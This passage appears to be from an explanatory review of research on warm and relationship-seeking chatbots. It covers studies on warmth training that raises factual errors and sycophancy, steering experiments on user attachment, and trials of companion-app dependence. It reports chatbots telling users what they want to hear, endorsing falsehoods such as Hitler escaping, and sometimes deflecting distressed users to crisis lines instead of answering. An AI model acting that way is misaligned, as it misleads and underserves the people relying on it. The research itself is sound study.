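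The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* gives an example in which chatbots were asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina in 1945. An original model answered that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker on 30 April. The warm version invited the user to explore the story together and said that many people believe he escaped. It said there was no definitive proof, but then cited declassified American documents in support of the idea.

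### How many more mistakes the warm models made

The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four sets of questions. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on popular falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for the model and the task, the average increase was 7.43 points. That is substantial, because the original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task.

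When the user expressed sadness, as in "I'm feeling down about everything lately", the accuracy gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points.

The paper's abstract gives a more dramatic range of 10 to 30 points. The smaller figures are averages over all five models, whereas gaps in the upper part of that range come from particular models under unfavourable conditions. The earlier version of the paper reports the gaps for each model, averaged over the four sets of questions:

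| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | User is sad and states a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

Half of these gaps are below 10 points, including all of GPT-4o's, so the average of 7.43 describes the typical effect better than the abstract does. Sadness made the gap much wider for Qwen and both Llamas, but narrower for GPT-4o and Mistral Small.

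Sycophancy explains only part of the 11-point gap for false beliefs. In the earlier version's analysis, the warm models made 7.6 points more errors than the originals when the user stated no belief, and 11.0 points more when the user stated a false one, so the false belief added only about 3.4 points. Some of the other mistakes seem to come more from carelessness than from agreeing with the user. In one sample, a user asked the warm GPT-4o for the deadliest war in which the United States did not take part. The model said how special it was that the user felt comfortable sharing, answered "World War II", and added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

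### Ruling out other explanations

The warm models seem to have mostly kept their general abilities. Fine-tuning can damage these abilities, which would cause mistakes whatever the model's tone. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice academic exam, and on a set of school mathematics problems, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

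Length explains little of the gap. Warm replies were shorter (734 characters on average, compared with 877), and longer replies tended to contain fewer errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

The researchers also trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on a "cold" version of the same conversations, with concise, emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above those of the original models to 13 below. According to the earlier version of the paper, GPT-4o wrote the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual errors introduced when the replies were made warm would probably have remained in the cold ones, so they are unlikely to explain the warm models' mistakes. The comparison is less exact for GPT-4o, because its warm version was trained with larger adjustments at each step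 than its cold version.

The researchers also instructed three models to be warm instead of training them to be. This had a smaller and less consistent effect on accuracy. In the earlier version's results, Qwen 32B lost 4 points of accuracy on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief. Llama 70B gained 4 points on plain questions and lost a similar amount only when the user was wrong and also sad or angry.

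### A replication with a neutral control

A direct style might itself improve accuracy, so the cold models aren't a neutral comparison. A better control is a model trained on the same conversations with their original replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues used this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), with small versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. They rebuilt the Oxford dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained one copy of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites.

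On the tests of general knowledge, popular falsehoods and medicine, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points in the copy trained on the original replies and 5.9 points in the copy trained on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. A model trained on long, varied chats may lose some of its skill at answering short factual questions, whether or not the chats are warm.

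This seriously weakens any claim that warmth caused all of the damage in small models, but it is less of a problem for claims about larger ones. The cold models in the Oxford study didn't lose much accuracy. They had at least 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with about 8 billion in the models Shi and colleagues used, and they trained on about a tenth as many conversations. The Oxford model most similar to Shi and colleagues' models, Llama 8B, was also the only one to lose much general ability. Settling the matter would require training the larger models on the original replies.

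The replication also provides little evidence about sycophancy. Before any extra training, its three models sided with the user at least 93% of the time on the sycophancy test, so warmth training could hardly have made them more agreeable. Another limitation is that two of the three accuracy tests were multiple-choice. The Oxford models had kept their scores on multiple-choice questions while making more mistakes in open conversation.

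Shi and colleagues also criticise the SocioT Warmth score. When they compared two replies to the same question, the one that people found more empathetic scored higher only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. This is a good reason not to use the score to measure empathy, but it doesn't invalidate the Oxford result, because human raters had confirmed that the replies in the Oxford study were warmer.

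Their tests of instructions partly support the Oxford study. Telling GPT-4o mini to be warm in every reply reduced its accuracy on general knowledge questions from 73% to 62%. It scored highest on those questions when told to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. However, telling the small Llama model to be warm considerably improved its mathematics scores, perhaps because the longer prompt led it to work through the problems.

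### What the mistakes say about understanding

The warm models could still pass an academic exam, so the training seems to have changed their answers to people more than their underlying knowledge. Suppose someone who is frightened and alone asks a chatbot whether coughing can stop a heart attack. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models answer that this is a hoax, whereas a warm one might describe coughing as "an interesting response" that can sometimes bring relief. The person needs to be told that coughing doesn't work and that they should call an ambulance.

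A model that understood what a user needed and acted on it would not mislead them. Warmth training can therefore make a reply seem more caring but serve the user less well.

However, the study doesn't show that the warm models were worse at understanding people's feelings. Its questions had factual answers, and the researchers added the sentence about sadness from a short list. A warm model might recognise the sadness but have learned that a close friend doesn't contradict someone who is down. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest that because people often soften the truth or tell white lies to protect a relationship, warm language may tend to appear alongside agreement in human writing. A model that learns to use more warm language may then also agree more.

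Other experiments fit this explanation. Anthropic made Claude more sycophantic by strengthening its "loving" vector, without training it on any rewritten replies. Shah and Mishra (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had 13 small models play 275 characters and found that more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in nine of the models. This is weaker evidence, because psychologists' measures of agreeableness include cooperation as well as kindness, so some connection with sycophancy is to be expected.

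Emotional messages can also cause mistakes in a model not trained to be warm. When Shi and colleagues added emotional statements to medical reasoning questions, the original Llama's accuracy dropped from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes responded to the distress by directing the user to crisis support instead of answering the question.

### Teaching warmth without agreement

One objection to the Oxford study is that its training data may have taught agreement along with warmth. GPT-4o was instructed to validate people's feelings, and most of the conversations probably gave it little reason to disagree with anyone. The data would then contain thousands of friendly replies but few that told someone they were wrong. If so, including more examples of friendly disagreement might fix the problem.

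In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) rewrote conversations from the same source. They made the users' messages sceptical and blunt, then made the replies warm and calming, so that the models trained on examples of staying friendly with difficult users. The resulting models generally behaved more safely than models given ordinary warmth training, and they were still warmer than the original models.

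Both halves of the rewrite mattered. When Cheung and Yang changed only the users' messages, two of the four models became less warm than they had been before training. But they didn't test sycophancy or factual accuracy in conversation, so it isn't clear whether their method would prevent the mistakes the Oxford study found. Scores on MMLU fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points.

Shi and colleagues built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. They matched the tone of the replies to the task, making them direct for mathematics, firm for false claims, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. For comparison, they made a version in which every reply was warm. Training on either version did little damage to factual accuracy, which supports their argument about mismatched data, although training on similar questions would help any model.

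The two versions differed more on honesty. One test checks whether pressure makes a model contradict the beliefs it otherwise states. The always-warm versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek scored 0.27, 0.22 and 0.55, while the versions with matched tones scored 0.42, 0.51 and 0.62. This suggests that constant warmth does reduce honesty, despite the paper's title, though the firm replies may also have taught the models to disagree.

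Another objection is that large developers train a chatbot's personality with longer and more careful procedures than fine-tuning on 1,617 rewritten conversations, and these procedures might avoid the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues accept this, but expect many makers of companion apps to use simple fine-tuning like theirs.

Anthropic has described the same trade-off between warmth and reducing sycophancy in its own models. In December 2025, it reported how often they corrected course when they took over an older conversation that had gone wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 37% of cases and the larger Opus 4.5 in only 10%, and Anthropic attributed these results to the trade-off. In 2026, it added training data about relationship advice, where Claude was often sycophantic. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often there as Opus 4.6, and it improved on other subjects too. The lower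 rate alone doesn't show that the replies stayed equally warm.

The Oxford models also date from 2024, and newer ones may handle the conflict between warmth and accuracy better. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models in conversations where a simulated user kept pressing for agreement. They scored sycophancy separately from whether the model properly acknowledged the user's feelings. For instance, someone humiliated by his friends for saying the Earth is flat deserves sympathy for the humiliation and a correct answer about the Earth.

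With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for it. Nearly all these failures came after the first reply, so the Oxford study, which asked single questions, may miss much of the problem. All but one of the models almost always acknowledged feelings.

Instructions to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy but made the replies colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while its rate of failing to acknowledge feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, while its rate of failing to acknowledge feelings rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. Users tend to prefer moderately warm models, so few developers would want to reduce sycophancy by making replies this much colder.

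Pulipaka and colleagues then wrote instructions that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, and tried them on four of the models. Sycophancy fell to 24.9% for Gemini and 8.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The models gave in more often than under the accuracy-first instructions, but still much less than usual. They also stayed warm, with each failing to acknowledge feelings in at most two of 110 conversations. The researchers had adjusted these instructions by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so the improvement may be smaller with real users.

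## Does a relationship-seeking chatbot cause attachment?

Making a model warmer can change what it tells people. Whether it also changes how people feel about the model is harder to find out, because users normally choose their own chatbots. People who get attached easily may pick the friendliest one, so a survey could find the most attached users on the warmest apps even if the warmth had no effect on them. Random assignment solves this problem. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test so far, and it used random assignment with about 3,500 adults in the UK. The researchers work at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

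The study varied relationship-seeking behaviour, which goes beyond a warm tone. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, simulates emotion and talks as though it had a life of its own. It also confides more in the user over time and appears invested in them.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other. A smoker may crave a cigarette that he will barely enjoy, and plenty of people keep scrolling through a feed that bores them.

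Kirk and colleagues draw on the idea from addiction research that dependence can develop when repeated exposure separates wanting from liking, so that people keep wanting something they like less and less. In rare, severe cases, such as gambling addiction, this ruins lives. More often, the activity just takes time from sleep, exercise or friends.

Fading pleasure and growing attachment aren't always a bad sign. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the excitement of a marriage also fades as the attachment deepens, which is healthy if the couple come to understand each other better. They therefore also measured whether users felt increasingly understood and whether their wellbeing improved.

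### Five versions of one model

The researchers steered Meta's Llama 3.1 70B by adding or subtracting a single direction in its activations, with a strength λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it was unmodified, and at 1 it was the most relationship-seeking version in the study. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that the model seemed more relationship-seeking as λ rose and that its replies stayed coherent.

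One reason to steer the model instead of instructing it is that users can override a chatbot's instructions. The researchers simulated users who asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, for instance by telling the model to act more like a tool. Models given only instructions shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than 0.25.

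In the main trial, 2,028 adults from a sample that matched the UK census on age, gender and race signed up. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 stayed to the end. Each person talked to one randomly chosen version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, between April and June 2025.

The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss personal matters such as health, work and relationships, and the other half to debate UK policy with a chatbot that argued in favour of a proposal. Separately, they randomly assigned half the participants to a chatbot with a memory, in the form of summaries of their earlier conversations.

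After each conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the chatbot was. On Fridays they also answered questions about attachment. A comparison group of 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session with one of the five versions and, about a month later, answered follow-up questions.

### What changed over the month

The main results compare the two relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the two distant ones (λ below 0). All the measures below run from 0 to 100.

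| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus distant | Emotional minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.4 | +2.1 |
| Engaging | +5.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | +1.9 (not significant) |
| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relied on the chatbot | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
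| Saw the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |

After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the distant versions rose by 0.19. Kirk and colleagues describe the narrowing as habituation, meaning that the relationship-seeking versions lost their appeal with exposure, but slightly more than half of it came from participants finding the distant versions more engaging over time.

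Sadness, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress and use as their main measure of attachment, moved in the opposite direction. Averaged over the month, it was 6.04 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions, and rose faster the more relationship-seeking the chatbot was.

Participants also felt more understood by the relationship-seeking versions, by 10.34 points. This is one of the clearest demonstrations that a chatbot's manner can make users feel more understood even when it understands them no better. All five versions were the same model with the same knowledge, and between λ = −1 and λ = 1 most scores on standard tests stayed within 2% to 5% of the ordinary Llama's. Nobody tested whether steering changed the model's emotional understanding, but there is little reason to think steering improved it.

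The feeling of being understood also faded, by 1.70 points a week overall and faster with the more relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with a healthy relationship, in which understanding grows. The feeling may fade because users gradually notice the recurring formula in chatbots' sympathetic replies, but the researchers didn't test this, and the feeling also faded among people who talked to the distant versions.

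Liking, sadness and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at moderate values of λ, then fell as the chatbot became more relationship-seeking. Too much friendliness seems to have put people off.

Memory had no effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the chatbot, but those whose chatbot remembered them saw it as slightly more of a friend (3.0 points).

The topic of conversation affected some outcomes more than the chatbot's manner did. Emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as relationship-seeking did, and this effect grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the last. But the reliance score includes whether people had acted on the chatbot's advice that week, and someone discussing a job interview has more chances to do that than someone debating bus fares.

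Relationship-seeking also affected what people believed about AI in general. After a month, participants who had used relationship-seeking versions rated AI assistants 11.0 points higher on how conscious they seem and 4.9 points higher on a set of questions about whether they really are conscious or have feelings. Most participants still thought AI assistants weren't conscious. A single session with a relationship-seeking version had no detectable effect on these beliefs a month later.

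### Wellbeing

If the attachment had benefited people, one might expect their health to have improved. Participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health.

Relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on emotional or social health scores. The estimated effect was −0.02 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and 0.05 for social health (−0.04 to 0.13). A large average effect in either direction is therefore unlikely, at least for a few minutes of conversation a day over four weeks. A small number of people could still have been seriously harmed without much change in the average.

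People's moods were 2.9 points higher on a 100-point scale right after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot than after talking to a distant one. This benefit shrank over the month.

Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.09 standard deviations. On a bell curve, this would put the average person in the emotional group at about the 46th percentile of the political group. The emotional conversations may not have hurt anyone, since the emotional group ended about level with people who had only one session, while the political group ended slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people spent time on conversations that did them no good when something else might have helped.

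It is odd that debating government policy with a chatbot should improve anyone's emotional health, and this comparison between the two studies wasn't randomised. But spending time with AI seems to do some social harm. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, found that ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks, although most of them used AI mainly for practical tasks.

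### The dependence profile

Averages can't show whether the same people who liked the chatbot less were also the ones who grew sadder at losing it. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated two trends for each participant. One was for liking, based on the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and the other was for wanting, based on the weekly ratings of sadness. The direction of the two trends puts each person in one of four groups:

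| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The 23.4% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less have what the researchers consider a sign of developing dependence. To express how much a relationship-seeking chatbot adds to that figure, they borrow a measure from epidemiology called the number needed to harm. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one extra person to be harmed, and the formula is

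1/(risk among the exposed − risk among the unexposed)

Relationship-seeking versions led to about one extra case for every 20 people exposed, or five per 100, compared with distant versions. Together with the odds ratio of 1.32 that Kirk and colleagues report, this implies that roughly 26% of people with a relationship-seeking version had the profile, compared with 21% of people with a distant one. Most of the people who had the profile after using a relationship-seeking version would therefore probably have had it with a distant one too.

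The number needed to harm was 28 for emotional topics compared with political ones, or about 3.6 extra cases per 100. A relationship-seeking chatbot that talks about emotional topics is closest to how people use companion apps. Its number needed to harm was 12 compared with a distant chatbot that talked about politics, or about 8.3 extra cases per 100.

These numbers are less alarming than a doctor's prediction that one patient in 12 will become dependent, because "harm" here means having two trend lines that point in particular directions. Nobody showed that people with this profile slept badly, neglected their friends or had trouble stopping.

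Participants could also easily show this profile of rising wanting and falling liking by chance. Wanting rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 42.5%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 29% (0.682 × 0.425) would show both. The actual figure, 23.4%, is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together. The evidence therefore comes from the differences between the randomised conditions, since the group's existence does not show that anything unusual was happening to a quarter of the participants.

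Even those differences have a less worrying explanation. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions started high and tended to fall, while ratings of the distant versions started lower and rose. A person whose opinion of a chatbot improves can't be in the dependence group, however sad they become. A chatbot that makes a better first impression will therefore put more people in that group, even if both kinds leave people equally sad.

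The statistical tests were one-sided, too. They counted only differences in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least that large by chance. Doubling the reported values gives 0.024 for relationship-seeking, 0.074 for emotional topics and 0.008 for the combination. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the result for emotional topics would lose significance. Kirk and colleagues also compared how far wanting had outpaced liking, not just the directions, and found clear differences, though again with one-sided tests.

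### Is sadness attachment?

The main measure of attachment is agreement with a single statement, that the user feels sad that the week's conversations with the AI are finished. In attachment theory, distress at separation is only one of four functions of a bond. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, lists the others as wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them for comfort in distress, and using them as a secure base from which to explore the world. The reliance questions come close to measuring comfort-seeking, because they cover whether people wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, but no question covers the secure base.

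Some researchers think that chatbots already serve all four functions. Julian De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show each of them, according to an article from Harvard. His evidence includes a study of 14 Replika users. But the review that Dolan reports, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and concluded that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a behavioural addiction. By the review's standards, relying on a chatbot for reassurance is a disorder only if people lose control of the habit, let it crowd out other things or carry on despite harm.

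The trial couldn't detect most of those signs because the researchers decided when people talked to the chatbot and roughly for how long, so someone who wanted to keep chatting late into the night couldn't. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk from the AI Security Institute (Gausen, 2025), describes falling enjoyment and rising demand as addiction-like. The trial supports that description only in that addictions can show a similar pattern. It gives good evidence that relationship-seeking strengthens users' bond with the chatbot, but not that it causes emotional dependence.

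The sadness was also mild. On the scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", participants on average leaned towards disagreeing that they were sad.

The rise in sadness over time is harder to interpret than the difference between versions, because it came mostly from the final week. On the first three Fridays, "finished this week" meant until Monday, but on the last one it meant for good. People may well be sadder about a permanent ending than a weekend break, so the trend could reflect a change in what the question was asking rather than growing attachment. That change can't explain the 6-point difference between versions, since everyone faced the same last Friday, or why sadness rose faster with the more relationship-seeking versions. However, the gap between the most and least relationship-seeking versions grew by only about 1.2 points a week.

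### Saying goodbye

Because people may report feelings they don't act on, Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. Forty-four per cent did so. They had reported more sadness than those who left (65.6 against 35.9), which is some evidence that the sadness question measures something real.

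On average, though, people with a relationship-seeking version were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with a distant one. Goodbyes were most common with moderately relationship-seeking versions, but they were also fairly common with the coldest. The researchers suspect that people were curious how the coldest version would respond to a goodbye. Consistent with this, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to it felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. But the researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and the test would have been more convincing if people with relationship-seeking versions had been more likely to say goodbye on average, as predicted.

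People who used the chatbot for a month said goodbye more often than people who had a single session (43.9% against 28.0%). But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the two studies, and those who signed up for a month of daily conversations may already have been keener on chatbots. Manners may also explain some of the gap, since many people would leave a stranger at a party without saying goodbye but would say it to a colleague they had worked with for a month.

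The wish for future companionship is better evidence of wanting. Participants rated how likely they were to seek companionship or emotional support from AI before and after the trial. In a randomised comparison that adjusted for the earlier ratings, the relationship-seeking versions raised the rating by 5.8 points. A single session with one of these versions had no detectable effect a month later. These ratings are still stated intentions, and nobody has reported whether the participants went on to use companion apps.

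### What else the steering changed

The study mainly compares relationship-seeking chatbots with deliberately cold ones, leaving out the ordinary Llama between them. Hardly anyone uses a chatbot designed to keep them at a distance. Some of the 6-point difference in sadness may come from the cold versions discouraging attachment, so a user who switched from an ordinary chatbot to a relationship-seeking one might see a smaller change.

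The steering also made the model more sycophantic. In the researchers' tests, sycophancy rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than they used in the trial. Participants may therefore have become attached partly because the chatbot agreed with them, and not only because it joked and confided in them. Companion apps may also combine these traits, but a developer who wanted to keep the friendliness and remove the attachment would need to know which trait caused the attachment.

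Llama 3.1 dates from 2024 and was well behind the best models even during the trial. A newer model might hold people's interest for longer, or understand them well enough that they felt more understood over time instead of less. It could also be better at noticing when a user needs other people. It is therefore hard to guess whether the trial overstates or understates the effect a newer model would have, and no direct reply or replication seems to have appeared yet.

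The study provides less evidence about who is most at risk. People who already used AI heavily reported more sadness (11.4 points) and much more interest in future companionship (19.9 points) than people who rarely or never used it. People with worse social health found the chatbot less engaging but were more interested in AI companionship afterwards, a small example of wanting without liking. But none of 104 tests showed that any group reacted especially strongly to the combination of a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics. Heavy users were more attached to every version of the chatbot, so their habits may reflect a general enthusiasm for AI.

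### Training on first impressions

The shrinking lead in engagement matters for training chatbots because RLHF relies on first impressions. If a friendly style leads by 11 points on the first day and 4 points a month later, a reward model built on first-day judgements will overvalue it and undervalue a more reserved style that people come to appreciate. The moderately relationship-seeking versions were the best liked and also produced the most attachment, so a developer who trained for high ratings could end up near that level of relationship-seeking without intending to make users attached.

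Chatbots may already be growing more relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score how relationship-seeking the replies were on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 matched the steered Llama at λ = 0.27, about halfway between the ordinary version and the first relationship-seeking one in the trial. These results rely on automated scoring, and the prompts were written to bring out this trait, so everyday conversations may show less of it. The cause also can't be determined from the trend alone, and developers may have made their models friendlier on purpose.

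Ratings collected after a month instead of a minute would still favour friendliness, though less strongly. Participants found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging even at the twentieth session. However, they rated the two kinds of chatbot as equally helpful throughout, which suggests that a developer could make a chatbot somewhat less friendly without making it less useful.

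## What do other trials and usage data say about dependence?

Kirk and colleagues assigned each participant a chatbot and set how often they used it. Outside a trial, people choose whether to confide in a chatbot. Estimates of how many do so depend heavily on what researchers count.

### How common emotional use is

About half of American adults and 64% of American teenagers use chatbots for any purpose, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Social use is less common. Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026) describes a study of 2,149 adults from the UK, the US, Canada and Australia in which 26% to 30% reported social use in each survey round. But the researchers counted asking for advice on a life decision as social use, so some of these people may have wanted advice rather than company.

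Most American teenagers have tried an AI companion, but few use one for support. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once, 13% used one daily, and 12% used one for emotional or mental health support.

A 2026 survey of 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the US found a higher figure. According to Silicon Canals, at least a third reported some behaviour related to attachment, but the list included using polite language, which many people do out of habit. More strikingly, 21% named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets.

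Much of this use happens on ordinary chatbots rather than companion apps. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) analyses a survey of 467 British and American adults who talk to AI socially. Three quarters of the companions they named were general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a fifth came from dedicated apps such as Replika. Respondents averaged 5.5 hours a week, with a standard deviation of 7.5 hours, so a minority must have spent far longer than the rest.

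### What ChatGPT's records show

OpenAI's data show a similar concentration. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used a language model to look for emotional cues in more than three million conversations, without any person reading them. The model checked, for example, whether the user was seeking support and whether ChatGPT had used a pet name.

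The researchers focused on people who spoke to ChatGPT aloud. They defined heavy users as those who, on at least one day, were among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages. Even among about 6,000 of these users, the majority almost never triggered most of the emotional categories. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users for each category, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

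Emotional cues stayed level or declined over the study period for most heavy users but increased for a small group. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether ChatGPT had encouraged the increase or something in these users' lives, such as a breakup, had caused it. Only a minority of the 4,076 users they surveyed considered ChatGPT a friend. These data are from late 2024, so the proportions may have changed. An emotional conversation also isn't in itself a sign of dependence.

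### The MIT and OpenAI trial

To study cause and effect, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a four-week trial, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants had to use a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day but could use it for as long as they liked. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study.

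The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a neutral, more distant one. They also randomly assigned each person to get personal prompts, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, to get practical ones, such as learning to budget, or to talk about anything. This made nine conditions with about 109 people in each.

Four questionnaires measured the outcomes: loneliness (eight questions on a scale from 1 to 4), contact with other people (six questions, 0 to 5), emotional dependence (nine questions, 1 to 5) and problematic use (also 1 to 5). Participants first answered the questions about dependence and problematic use after a week with the chatbot, so the trial would have missed any dependence that developed in the first few days and then stayed level.

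The first version of the results, from March 2025, adjusted for how long people had used the chatbot. After that adjustment, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. People given personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than people who could talk about anything.

This adjustment can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the condition may affect how long people use the chatbot. Suppose an engaging voice gets even casual users to talk for ten minutes a day, while only the keenest users type for that long. If we compared people who spent ten minutes a day, we would then be comparing casual voice users with keen text users, who may have been lonelier from the start.

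The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes. This result, the trial's main causal finding, replaces the earlier findings about voice and topic. With about 330 people in each of the text and voice groups, the trial would probably have detected a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT at all makes people dependent, because every participant used it.

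People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever experimental condition they were in, and the top tenth by time spent became more dependent and saw less of other people over the month. Fang and colleagues also found more dependence among those who trusted the chatbot more and found it more socially attractive. These results are all correlations, since the researchers didn't assign people to talk for longer or to trust the chatbot.

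The link with social contact was also weak. Time spent with the chatbot had a correlation of −0.22 with the change in contact with other people, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who had less contact at the start also used the chatbot slightly more. The researchers could adjust for differences at the start, but not for events during the month. Someone whose best friend moved away in the second week might see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other.

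The trial also shows that usage records can be misleading. In ordinary use, spoken conversations triggered most of the emotional categories three to ten times as often as typed ones, but when the researchers decided who used voice, they found no clear sign that it made people more emotional. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Similarly, time spent could correlate with dependence because people who are already becoming dependent choose to talk for longer.

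Across all conditions, participants were on average less lonely at the end of the month, but they also socialised less. Every group used a chatbot, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

### Replika against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with the companion app Replika or, as a control, playing word games such as Wordle. The researchers checked daily screenshots to make sure participants were doing the task. After 21 days, 155 people remained.

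The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the task had affected their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial was likely to detect only effects of nearly half a standard deviation or more. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to after one and two weeks (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale in the first week). By the last day, this difference was no longer significant.

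Guingrich and Graziano think the effects depend on how human the chatbot seems to the user. People who wanted company more at the start later saw Replika as more humanlike, with traits such as feelings and consciousness (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more humanlike also reported a larger effect on their social lives (0.52), mostly for the better. In a statistical model, seeing Replika as humanlike accounted for about 57% of the connection between wanting company and reporting an effect on their social lives.

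This is weaker evidence of a mechanism than it appears, because nobody randomised how human Replika seemed. People who found it helpful may have come to see it as more human, rather than the reverse. Some participants also saw the word games as humanlike, and they reported larger social effects from the games. The coefficient in the same model was almost identical (0.31, compared with 0.30 for Replika), so part of the link may come from people who rate everything highly. On the separate questionnaire about social health, people who saw Replika as more humanlike showed no significant difference.

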